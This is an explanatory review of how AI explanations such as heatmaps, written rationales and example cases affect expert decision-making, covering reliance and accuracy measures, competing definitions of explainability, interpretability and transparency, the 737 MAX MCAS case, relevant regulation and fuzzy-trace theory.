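# Which explanations of AI outputs help expert users, and how explainability differs from interpretability

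## Experts, AI advice and what makes an explanation useful

Decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, air traffic controllers and reactor operators increasingly take such advice from AI systems. The advice often comes with an explanation, meaning anything shown beyond the output to help the user understand or judge that output. Researchers disagree about the narrower terms "explainability" and "interpretability". The practical question is whether a trained professional decides better with the explanation than without it.

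A radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The AI's output is one word, "pneumonia", with a heatmap, a coloured layer over the image marking the regions that contributed most to that output. The heatmap is brightest over the lower right lung. She has to accept or reject the diagnosis. If the bright patch covers a shadow that she would also read as pneumonia, she has some reason to accept it. If the patch is on the patient's shoulder, she has a reason to doubt it. But a correct diagnosis can come with a badly placed heatmap, and the diagnosis can be wrong even when the heatmap marks the relevant part of the lung, because the heatmap doesn't show whether the shadow there is pneumonia or a partial collapse. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked three experienced radiologists to grade AI diagnoses and their explanations separately, and found both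 kinds of mismatch.

An expert has to judge both the AI's advice and its explanation, and experts often find fault with the explanation. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers qualified to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and fully agreed with them 22.2% of the time. Commenting on an earlier study in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School called such maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

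### Who the expert is

The radiologist is an expert user because she has trained in the field of the decision, even if she knows nothing about machine learning. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue against placing people on one scale from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (what textbooks teach), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (what a person has lived through). Each of these can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider setting. A radiologist can know every X-ray sign of pneumonia without knowing how software computes a heatmap, while the engineer who built the heatmap may know none of those signs.

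People who use or are affected by the same medical tool also want different things from it. According to Suresh and colleagues, physicians need to reconcile the output with their clinical expectations and justify it to patients. Patients need some confidence in the recommendation and may have to explain it to their families. Other medical staff need to understand the decision as far as it affects the treatment they give, and developers need to monitor and improve the system. Patients may well decide whether to go ahead with the treatment, but they do not interpret the X-ray themselves and compare their reading with the AI's.

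Much of the experimental evidence on explanations comes from people who fit none of these descriptions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists 22 studies that objectively measured whether people accept AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Paid online participants may hardly look at an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), lay people predicted which students would drop out of university, and they spent under five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that page missed it, though the AI agreed there with the answer they had already given, so they had little reason to read on.

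Experts also differ in how much training they have. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) had 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists diagnose heart tracings with simulated AI advice and a written explanation. The residents' trust in such systems rose significantly over the session, but the specialists' did not. Both groups were doctors reading the same tracings, so "works for clinicians" may be too broad a description of any result.

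### The forms an explanation can take

A heatmap is one option among several. Six forms recur in the research:

- Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. On an image the scores become a heatmap; for a patient record they might be a list headed by "raised white cell count".
- Similar past cases are examples the system treats as close to the new one, such as three earlier X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses.
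- A counterfactual names a change in the input that would have changed the output: "with a normal temperature, this patient would have come out as low risk".
- Stated confidence is a number or a word attached to the advice, such as "pneumonia, 82%".
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, which a language model produces: "the shadow in the right lower lobe, together with the fever, suggests pneumonia".
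- A displayed plan shows what the system proposes to do next and the result it expects. On an air traffic controller's screen this could be the new route for an aircraft, drawn with the distance at which it would pass its neighbours.

All six examples are local explanations, which means each explains one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that it compares every new X-ray with a typical image of each disease. Doctors are used to both. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* draws on work by Alam, who found that physicians sometimes explain how a diagnostic process works and sometimes why a particular patient has a particular diagnosis. Alam also found that they use example cases, analogies, logical arguments and highlighted images to do this.

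### What "useful" can mean

A hospital might want the radiologist's heatmap to improve accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. A related goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Doctors can miss this goal through over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The hospital might also want doctors to work faster, have a lower workload (the mental effort each case takes), or trust the system enough to use it. It might also want them to learn from the heatmap, so that they read later X-rays better even without the AI.

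In an experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants were worse at catching the AI's errors with the form of explanation they liked best than with the one they liked least. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with the AI's diagnosis alone and 20 each with a heatmap, with written reasons, and with both. They liked written reasons best and heatmaps least, just below no explanation at all. They also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with written reasons, although its accuracy was the same by design. They spent 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 42.8 with written reasons. Over all images, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but when the AI was wrong, it was 6.2% lower with written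 reasons than with heatmaps.

Trust needs particular care because it is easy to ask about and tempting to report. Raees and Papangelis treat it as an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can count. A doctor can distrust a system and still rely on it at the end of a long shift. High ratings for an explanation are no more reliable a guide than trust. In the study by Cabitza and colleagues, a cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. Readers' ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with their trust at the end of the study (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet wrong explanations did not get significantly lower ratings than correct ones.

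A better test is whether people can tell good advice from bad. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) chose example cases to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around the lung). Medical experts who saw these explanations could predict the AI's diagnoses, and they certified the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

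Researchers can measure reliance on AI advice in two ways. One is to have the user decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases where the user and the AI differ. A user who was right and gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A user who was wrong and gets correct advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). If the user and the AI agree from the start, this procedure can't measure reliance. The other way is to show the advice together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this because in many workplaces people don't make a separate decision before the AI does, and because a first answer can anchor the second. However, "accepting advice" then includes every case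 in which the user would have given the same answer anyway.

### How accuracy can hide a loss

Schoeffer and colleagues also set out how reliance and accuracy fit together. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. A final decision can then be correct in only two ways: the AI was right and the expert accepted its advice, or the AI was wrong and the expert rejected it. Adding the two gives

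team accuracy = r·h + (1 − r)·c

where r is the AI's reliability (the share of cases in which its advice is correct), h is the rate at which the expert accepts correct advice, and c is the rate at which she rejects wrong advice. With more than two answers the second term needs a correction, because an expert can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another.

Suppose an AI with r = 0.8 advises an expert on 100 cases, so that 80 pieces of advice are correct and 20 are wrong. Without an explanation, the expert has h = 0.9 and c = 0.4. Explanation A changes these to h = 0.975 and c = 0.25, and explanation B changes them to h = 0.875 and c = 0.7. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

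| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Explanation A | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Explanation B | 70 | 14 | 84 |

Judged by accuracy alone, A and B look like nearly equal improvements, but they affect the expert's decisions differently. With A, she accepts 93 of 100 pieces of advice, up from 84, and catches five AI errors, down from eight. With B, she accepts only 76. She rejects ten correct diagnoses, up from eight, but catches 14 of the 20 errors.

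A does better than no explanation because correct advice is so much more common than wrong advice. At r = 0.8, one percentage point on h is worth four points on c, so anything that makes the expert more compliant can improve her overall accuracy even if she catches considerably fewer errors. This tradeoff gets worse as the AI becomes less reliable. In the first row, the expert makes 80 correct decisions, the same number she would have made by accepting everything, because the eight errors she caught cancel the eight correct diagnoses she rejected.

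Whether A is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do, which the formula doesn't measure. It counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as one wrong decision each. If the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers, the three extra errors she accepts under A could easily outweigh the six extra correct diagnoses she also accepts.

How often experts follow an AI does not determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and users who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

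Some real explanations have had effects like those of explanation A. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised participants' accuracy by getting them to accept more of the advice, but participants became no better at telling correct advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases made people more likely to switch to correct advice than feature attribution did. Compared with no explanation, they also made people 1.0% to 24.6% less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. The low end of that range is close to no effect, but the pattern matches explanation A.

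### Choosing the comparison

The gains of A and B in the table are relative to the first row, in which the expert sees the same advice without an explanation. If a researcher had instead compared A with experts working alone, and those experts got 70 cases right, A would seem to add 13 correct decisions, but ten of them would have come from the advice alone.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) divided 300 lay participants into three groups, which received no AI help, an AI's prediction, or the prediction with a simple rule explaining it. Both AI groups were more accurate than the group without AI at guessing from census data whether a person had a high or a low income, and the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only group, the improvement could have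 looked like an effect of the rule. When participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, neither form of AI help improved accuracy significantly.

The order of the conditions can also bias the results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 scans without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about a quarter. People are likely to be quicker, and probably more accurate, the second time they see a scan, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the heatmaps. Kayser and colleagues avoided this problem by using different images in each condition and shuffling the order of conditions for each participant. The same image classifier supplied the diagnosis throughout, so only the explanation changed.

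With language models, it is harder to vary the explanation while keeping the advice the same, because asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI, but only 7.2 points higher than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The 7.2-point difference is the relevant one for judging the explanation, but the diagnoses with step-by-step reasons were also correct slightly more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the others. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which every version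 of the advice was equally right or equally wrong, though that restriction also removed many of the cases in which the form of the advice could have mattered most.

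## What explainability, interpretability and transparency mean

A hospital that asks for an "explainable" or "interpretable" diagnostic system could receive quite different products that each fit a published definition: a system that prints out its calculation, one whose calculation is simple enough for a doctor to do by hand, or one that adds a plain sentence about what the result means for the patient. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

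### Mechanism and meaning

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one attempt to separate the two terms. Under its definitions, a system is explainable if someone can accurately describe the process that led to a specific output, and interpretable if a person can tell what that output means for a specific use, given the system's purpose and the user's goals and values.

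Broniatowski illustrates this with a doctor whose patient has an upper respiratory infection. An AI system recommends against antibiotics. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each symptom a weight (a coefficient), adds up the weights of the patient's symptoms, and converts the sum into a probability. The model covers ten symptoms, including sore throat, fever, cough and swollen lymph nodes, and estimates a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial.

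The explanation only lists the coefficients and the patient's symptoms and shows how they produce the 5–10% figure. The interpretation is that the likelihood that antibiotics would help is "virtually nil", that they could have uncomfortable side effects, and that using them unnecessarily could harm other people by promoting resistance. Both lead to the same recommendation of no further testing and no antibiotics.

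A calculation with invented coefficients shows what each version leaves out. Suppose the patient has a sore throat, a fever and a cough:

s = −3.3 + 0.6 (sore throat) + 0.9 (fever) − 0.8 (cough) = −2.6

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s) ≈ 7%

Suppose a nurse ticked "cough" by mistake. Without the cough, s is −1.8 and the probability is 14%, twice as high. A doctor who reads the calculation can notice a cough that her patient doesn't have, but she couldn't notice it from the three statements alone, because none of them mentions a symptom. Here the explanation would let the doctor catch the error, although Broniatowski regards explanations mainly as a tool for developers.

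An expert might also dispute how the interpretation rounds the number. Calling a 5–10% chance of bacterial illness "virtually nil" involves a judgement about which risks are worth worrying about. Broniatowski acknowledges that an expert might still prescribe, for instance because the patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. A doctor making that decision needs the percentage. The coefficients, however, don't account for side effects or resistance, and knowing that a cough counts for −0.8 doesn't help anyone weigh those harms against a small chance of benefit.

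Broniatowski illustrates the difference between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation for the light might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Most drivers never need the diagnostic code, which the mechanic reads with a special tool and can use to find out whether the engine or only the sensor is faulty.

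Expert users don't fit neatly into the role of driver or mechanic. A doctor doesn't repair the software, but she can't simply pass the problem on as the driver does, because she has to decide whether the warning is right. Broniatowski, drawing on a psychological theory of how people represent information, expects mechanistic detail to confuse users who know their own field but not machine learning. That may be true of a page of coefficients but much less true of the list of symptoms used in the calculation.

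NIST took up both definitions in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. In the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. The word "why" is ambiguous, though. If a driver asks why the light came on, "because the fuel flow is irregular" is a good answer, but it is an explanation by Broniatowski's definitions.

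The same problem appears in Broniatowski's other main example, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting a prospective tenant. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history. The explanation starts from the coefficients, but an analyst who reads them might well find that the missing rental history contributed most. The same fact can therefore appear in both the explanation and the interpretation, though it has to be true of the calculation in the first and help someone decide what to do in the second. Here, it tells the applicant to build up a rental history.

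NIST itself has not always separated explainability from interpretability. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported that NIST's draft principles for "explainable AI" require explanations to be meaningful to individual users and to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. Those principles therefore include meaning in explainability.

### Simple models and second models

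Many computer scientists distinguish interpretability from explainability differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the field. They might keep the number of variables small, since people can handle only about seven things at once, or force the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to explain a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

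Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. If the people who fill in the COMPAS forms get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take the charge into account themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. With a transparent model, they could see the omission directly.

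This last point matters a good deal for expert users, who often have information about a case that the system lacks. A doctor may have learned from a patient's daughter that the patient stopped taking his tablets a week ago. To adjust the AI's advice sensibly, the doctor has to know what information the system has already used.

Rudin's "interpretable" is close to what Broniatowski calls explainable. For Broniatowski, the list of antibiotic coefficients is an explanation. Rudin would call the model itself interpretable, although ten signs are slightly more than people can comfortably handle at once. Broniatowski objects that such models are interpretable mainly to data scientists, and gives the example of a model of pneumonia patients. Anyone could read from it that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others, but it took medical knowledge to recognise this as odd and to find the cause.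 Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Even once the cause was known, the model didn't show how to treat the next patient with asthma.

Broniatowski also cites an experiment in which a model with few features did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its errors, apparently because they had too much information. Rudin's best evidence is about developers. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading their models to find and correct false assumptions and problems in the data. This is a good reason for developers to prefer simple models, but it doesn't show whether a doctor or judge decides better with one.

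Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that interpretability is several ideas under one name. Lipton separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"), and divides transparency further:

- Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
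- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

A doctor with a pocket calculator could simulate the antibiotic model. It is less clearly decomposable, because each coefficient depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Similarly, "cough: −0.8" describes what a cough adds alongside the other nine signs, and it could change if someone removed one of them. Lipton also rejects the idea that certain types of model are transparent by nature, since a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

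*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) turns Lipton's three forms into levels, so a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is stricter than Lipton's version, in which a short formula with unlabelled inputs could count as simulatable because it is easy to calculate by hand, even though nobody could tell what its parts meant.

Rudin and Lipton apply different terms to heatmaps. Rudin treats a heatmap as a typical product of explainable machine learning, which she contrasts with interpretable models, while Lipton treats it as a form of post hoc interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability in terms of explanation. In the wording that Broniatowski quotes, it is the ability "to explain or to present [output] in understandable terms to a human".

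In technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) use "explainability" as an umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. They acknowledge that some people call this interpretability and use "explainability" differently, but they do not make the distinction themselves. They reserve "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose structure or content shows intelligibly how they decide. Access to a model's structure or content is not enough, because nobody can make sense of millions of parameters just by looking at them.

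| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Compared with Broniatowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski | What an output means for a purpose | How the mechanism produced the output | – |
| NIST | "Why", and what the output means to the user | "How" the system made a decision | Same distinction, looser wording |
| Rudin | A model with a constrained form | A second model that explains a black box | Largely reversed |
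| Lipton | Transparency and post hoc explanation together | No separate property | Merged under interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms | Part of interpretability | Merged under interpretability |
| ISO/IEC | Only "intrinsic interpretability", a property of some models | Anything that lets an audience comprehend the reasons for behaviour | Merged under explainability |

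### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whichever term people prefer, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. It is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader.

Rudin shows that an explanation can match most of a model's predictions but misrepresent how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a second model that uses race could still reproduce most of the first model's predictions. The resulting explanation of a prediction might be "because they are black", which would be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica built a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that a model of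 COMPAS's outputs can't establish which inputs COMPAS uses.

Agreement between outputs is therefore a weak test of faithfulness. ISO/IEC calls this agreement "behavioural accuracy", meaning how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. The second model in Rudin's example could score very well on this measure.

Rudin also argues more generally that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. She adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, users can't trust any of them. This is convincing when the explanation is a second model that stands in for the black box, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. The statement "COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge" leaves out nearly everything about COMPAS and is still completely faithful.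 Doctors also use plenty of tests that are wrong a tenth of the time, which they can do because they have some idea of when to doubt the result. Explanations of AI often don't give users enough information to do the same. Broniatowski criticizes SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, for not giving practitioners enough information to tell when its simplified account stops applying.

An implausible explanation can be useful if it is faithful. Broniatowski describes an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. The developers used LIME, a method that builds a simple approximation of a model around one case, and it highlighted the snow in the background. Snow is not a sign of a wolf, so the explanation exposed a fault in the classifier. An explanation that highlighted the animal's face would have been more plausible but would have hidden the fault. A heatmap that highlights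 the patient's shoulder could likewise reveal a fault to the radiologist, provided that it shows what the model actually used.

A faithful explanation may also contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Each may correctly mark the part of the image the network used, but neither shows how the network used it. Rudin adds that researchers often publish heatmaps only for the correct label, so readers can't notice the problem.

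Plausible explanations can be useful even when they reveal nothing about the mechanism. Lipton points out that people explain their decisions without knowing how their brains produced them, and others still find these explanations informative. A system that shows a doctor similar past cases may help her in the same way. A cardiologist provided the explanations in the heart-tracing study by Cabitza and colleagues. There was no AI mechanism for them to describe, so the study couldn't measure the effect of learning how an AI works.

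ISO/IEC distinguishes between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Both count as explanations when expressed in a way people can understand. The distinction is especially important for language models because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is also a rationale.

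### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

"Transparency" has at least as many meanings. NIST defines it as how much people who interact with an AI system can find out about the system and its outputs, whether or not they know they are interacting with one. ISO/IEC took its definition from an earlier standard but replaced "made available" with "communicated". This small change matters in practice, because a warning on page 300 of a manual is available but arguably hasn't been communicated to the people who operate the system. Lipton's definition is narrower than both and covers only how the model works.

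*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) explains that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, automation is transparent if an operator can observe its goals, activities, inner workings and effects. In remote operation and computer networking, a technology is transparent if it works so smoothly that users seem to deal directly with the task and don't notice the technology. Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the first quality "apparency" to avoid confusion.

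They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why the choice matters. Boeing wanted to fit larger engines to an existing aircraft and had to place them further forward and higher on the wing. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software involved no machine learning. It was meant to make the new aircraft handle like the older 737s that pilots already knew, and it acted without alerting them.

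Boeing meant MCAS to be transparent to pilots in the sense that they wouldn't notice it. The company left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model, and the US aviation regulator approved this. The designers considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system. The minutes of a Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification and training. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, faulty sensors misread the aircraft's angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The pilots tried to counteract a system they couldn't see or understand, and both aircraft crashed.

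Skraaning and colleagues argue that operators don't always need to see into automation. They give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of grip during braking and steering. It saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from a display of how it works while they skid. Too much information can also overload operators and distract them from their main task. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that even MCAS might have been safe as an invisible system if it had compared several sensors, and if the sensors had been easier to maintain and the cockpit displays clearer. On that view, Boeing's mistake was to hide a function that it wrongly presumed to be fail-safe.

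The accidents also illustrate the difference between mechanism and meaning. Suppose MCAS had displayed a message in the style of Broniatowski's interpretations, such as "nose too high, correcting". The message would have been short and relevant, but false in both accidents, because it would have relied on the same bad sensor reading. The wrongly ticked cough was a similar input error, but the pilots had much less time to notice theirs. It would have helped them more to know that software was moving the stabiliser and which sensor it was acting on.

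A neural network may be opaque even to its developers. For such systems, Skraaning and colleagues propose "attainable comprehension", a middle way between full understanding and invisibility. Operators would get the means to work out a simplified rationale for what the automation does. They compare this to a translucent box, which gives a useful but limited view of what is inside. Faithfulness remains a problem, because an operator who sees only the simplified rationale can't easily check it against how the system actually works.

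### How laws and regulators use the words

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between the academic definitions. Broniatowski cites two laws that protect people affected by automated decisions. Recital 71 of the EU's data protection regulation mentions a right to obtain an explanation of a decision and to challenge it. Regulation B, which covers US credit, is more exact and requires explanations to be faithful, though it doesn't use that word. A lender who turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

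The ISO/IEC specification is less strict. It notes that an explanation for someone affected by a decision can focus on the inputs that person can control, and so may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to how the system works. A lender who tells an applicant to pay off a credit card, without mentioning a more heavily weighted factor that the applicant can't change, may be giving helpful advice, but it would probably not be a sufficient explanation under Regulation B.

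Rules for professional users tend to start from what the professional has to do. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and override the system. These requirements are closest to what NIST calls interpretability, although the title of Article 13 refers to transparency. Because the Act does not define "interpret", a supplier could argue that a clear statement of what the output means is enough, while a hospital might reply that its doctors can't interpret an output correctly without knowing which inputs produced it.

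US law is closer to the hospital's position. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules, but only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. "Virtually nil" would hardly meet that condition on its own, though adding the ten signs and their weights would come much closer. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a system that finds pneumonia on X-rays is still a medical device, however well its outputs are explained.

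The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning separates explanations by audience. It uses "operational explainability" for explanations given to people who use a system in service, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. These explanations should provide relevant information at the right level of detail and at the right time. Developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need explanations with more technical depth, but not under the same time pressure. Skraaning and colleagues make much the same distinction for nuclear plants. They say automation should be comprehensible, so that operators can understand and predict its behaviour, and traceable, so that plant owners and regulators can find out how and why a failure happened.

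### Is the disagreement only about words?

The different definitions of explainability and interpretability would lead a designer to build different things and test them differently. The choice of label alone is only a matter of wording. The antibiotic model has the same coefficients whether Broniatowski calls it explainable or Rudin calls it interpretable, and ISO/IEC has written a specification without distinguishing the two terms.

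A designer who follows Broniatowski's definition of explainability would build a display of the calculation and test whether a technician can use it to find and repair a fault. To follow Broniatowski's definition of interpretability, the designer would have to ask doctors which distinctions matter to them, such as "could help" versus "almost certainly won't", and write statements based on those distinctions. The designer would then test whether doctors who read the statements prescribe well, including for unusually vulnerable patients to whom the general advice doesn't apply.

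Rudin would have the designer start earlier, with the model. If a few rules predict bacterial illness as well as a neural network does, Rudin would have the hospital use the rules. The designer would then measure the simple model's accuracy, the number of variables it uses, and perhaps Lipton's simulatability, measured by how long a doctor takes to work out the model's output from a patient's symptoms and how often she gets it right. If the designer kept the neural network and added a second model to explain it, the natural measure would be how often the two agree, but Rudin's example shows why that isn't enough.

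A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The three statements about antibiotics might lead most doctors to the right decision but not help a technician repair the system. A list of coefficients could be entirely faithful to the model but not change what anyone prescribes. A doctor might apply three simple rules correctly without knowing that the rules don't account for her patient's weakened immune system.

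A car's check-engine light shows how the definitions differ. In Broniatowski's sense, the light is interpretable to a driver if she knows it means she should take the car to a garage, even if she doesn't know what triggered it. In Rudin's sense, interpretability depends on the rule inside the car's computer, so a light that follows the rule "switch on when fuel flow leaves this range" is interpretable even if the driver ignores it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, explainability depends on the audience, so the same light could be explainable to a mechanic with a diagnostic tool and unexplainable to a driver without one.

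A hospital can avoid much of the confusion by leaving both words out of its order and describing what doctors must be able to do. It could require that doctors notice a wrongly entered symptom in nine cases out of ten, or that they override the advice for patients with weakened immunity. A supplier can test either requirement with real doctors, and neither depends on how explainability is defined.

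## Why experts may need different explanations from novices

Doctors know far more about a medical case than lay people do, and this could change what an explanation does for them. Two approaches from psychology, fuzzy-trace theory and naturalistic decision making, describe how experts think. The verification account and the decision-theoretic account concern what an explanation can add to anyone's decision. Research on teaching also raises the possibility that help for beginners can hinder experts.

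### Gist and detail

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store information in several forms at once. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 7% risk of bacterial infection stores both the figure (the verbatim representation) and what it means to her, perhaps "hardly any risk" (the gist). Reyna (2018) argues in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that most adults decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes their options, and make finer distinctions only when they have to.

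Two choices between gambles illustrate this. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the $5 million gamble. In both pairs, the option with the larger prize is worth $390,000 more on average, so anyone who went by averages would choose it both times. According to Reyna, people decide the first choice by comparing some money with possibly none. In the second, both options may pay nothing, so people have to compare less money with more.

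Reliance on gist grows with experience. In *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, Reyna and Lloyd (2006) compared how students and physicians judged nine hypothetical patients at three levels of risk. The more knowledgeable groups were better at telling the levels apart, although they used fewer kinds of information. Broniatowski concludes that experts prefer to base decisions on what an output means, which the theory separates from how the system produced it. A radiologist should therefore gain more from "probably an infection that needs treatment today" than from an explanation of how the network calculated its score.

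The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the evidence, though. A cardiologist who uses three facts out of ten chooses them herself, but if the screen shows only three, a designer has made that choice and may have left out the one that matters for this patient.

An expert's gist can also be bad. Reyna describes physicians who knew that antibiotics don't work against viruses but still endorsed the thought "why not take a risk?" for a very sick patient whose infection was probably viral. Reyna suggests persuading them that the chance of a bacterial infection is nil and the chance of side effects is not. If that is right, a doctor who reads "5–10%" may remember "some chance" and prescribe, while one who reads "virtually nil" doesn't, so whoever words the explanation has considerable influence over the prescription. Professional experience may not protect against the effects of wording. *Intelligence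 Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which 36 US intelligence agents made 30 choices worded as gains or as losses. The wording swayed the agents more than it swayed college students, and the agents were more confident in their answers.

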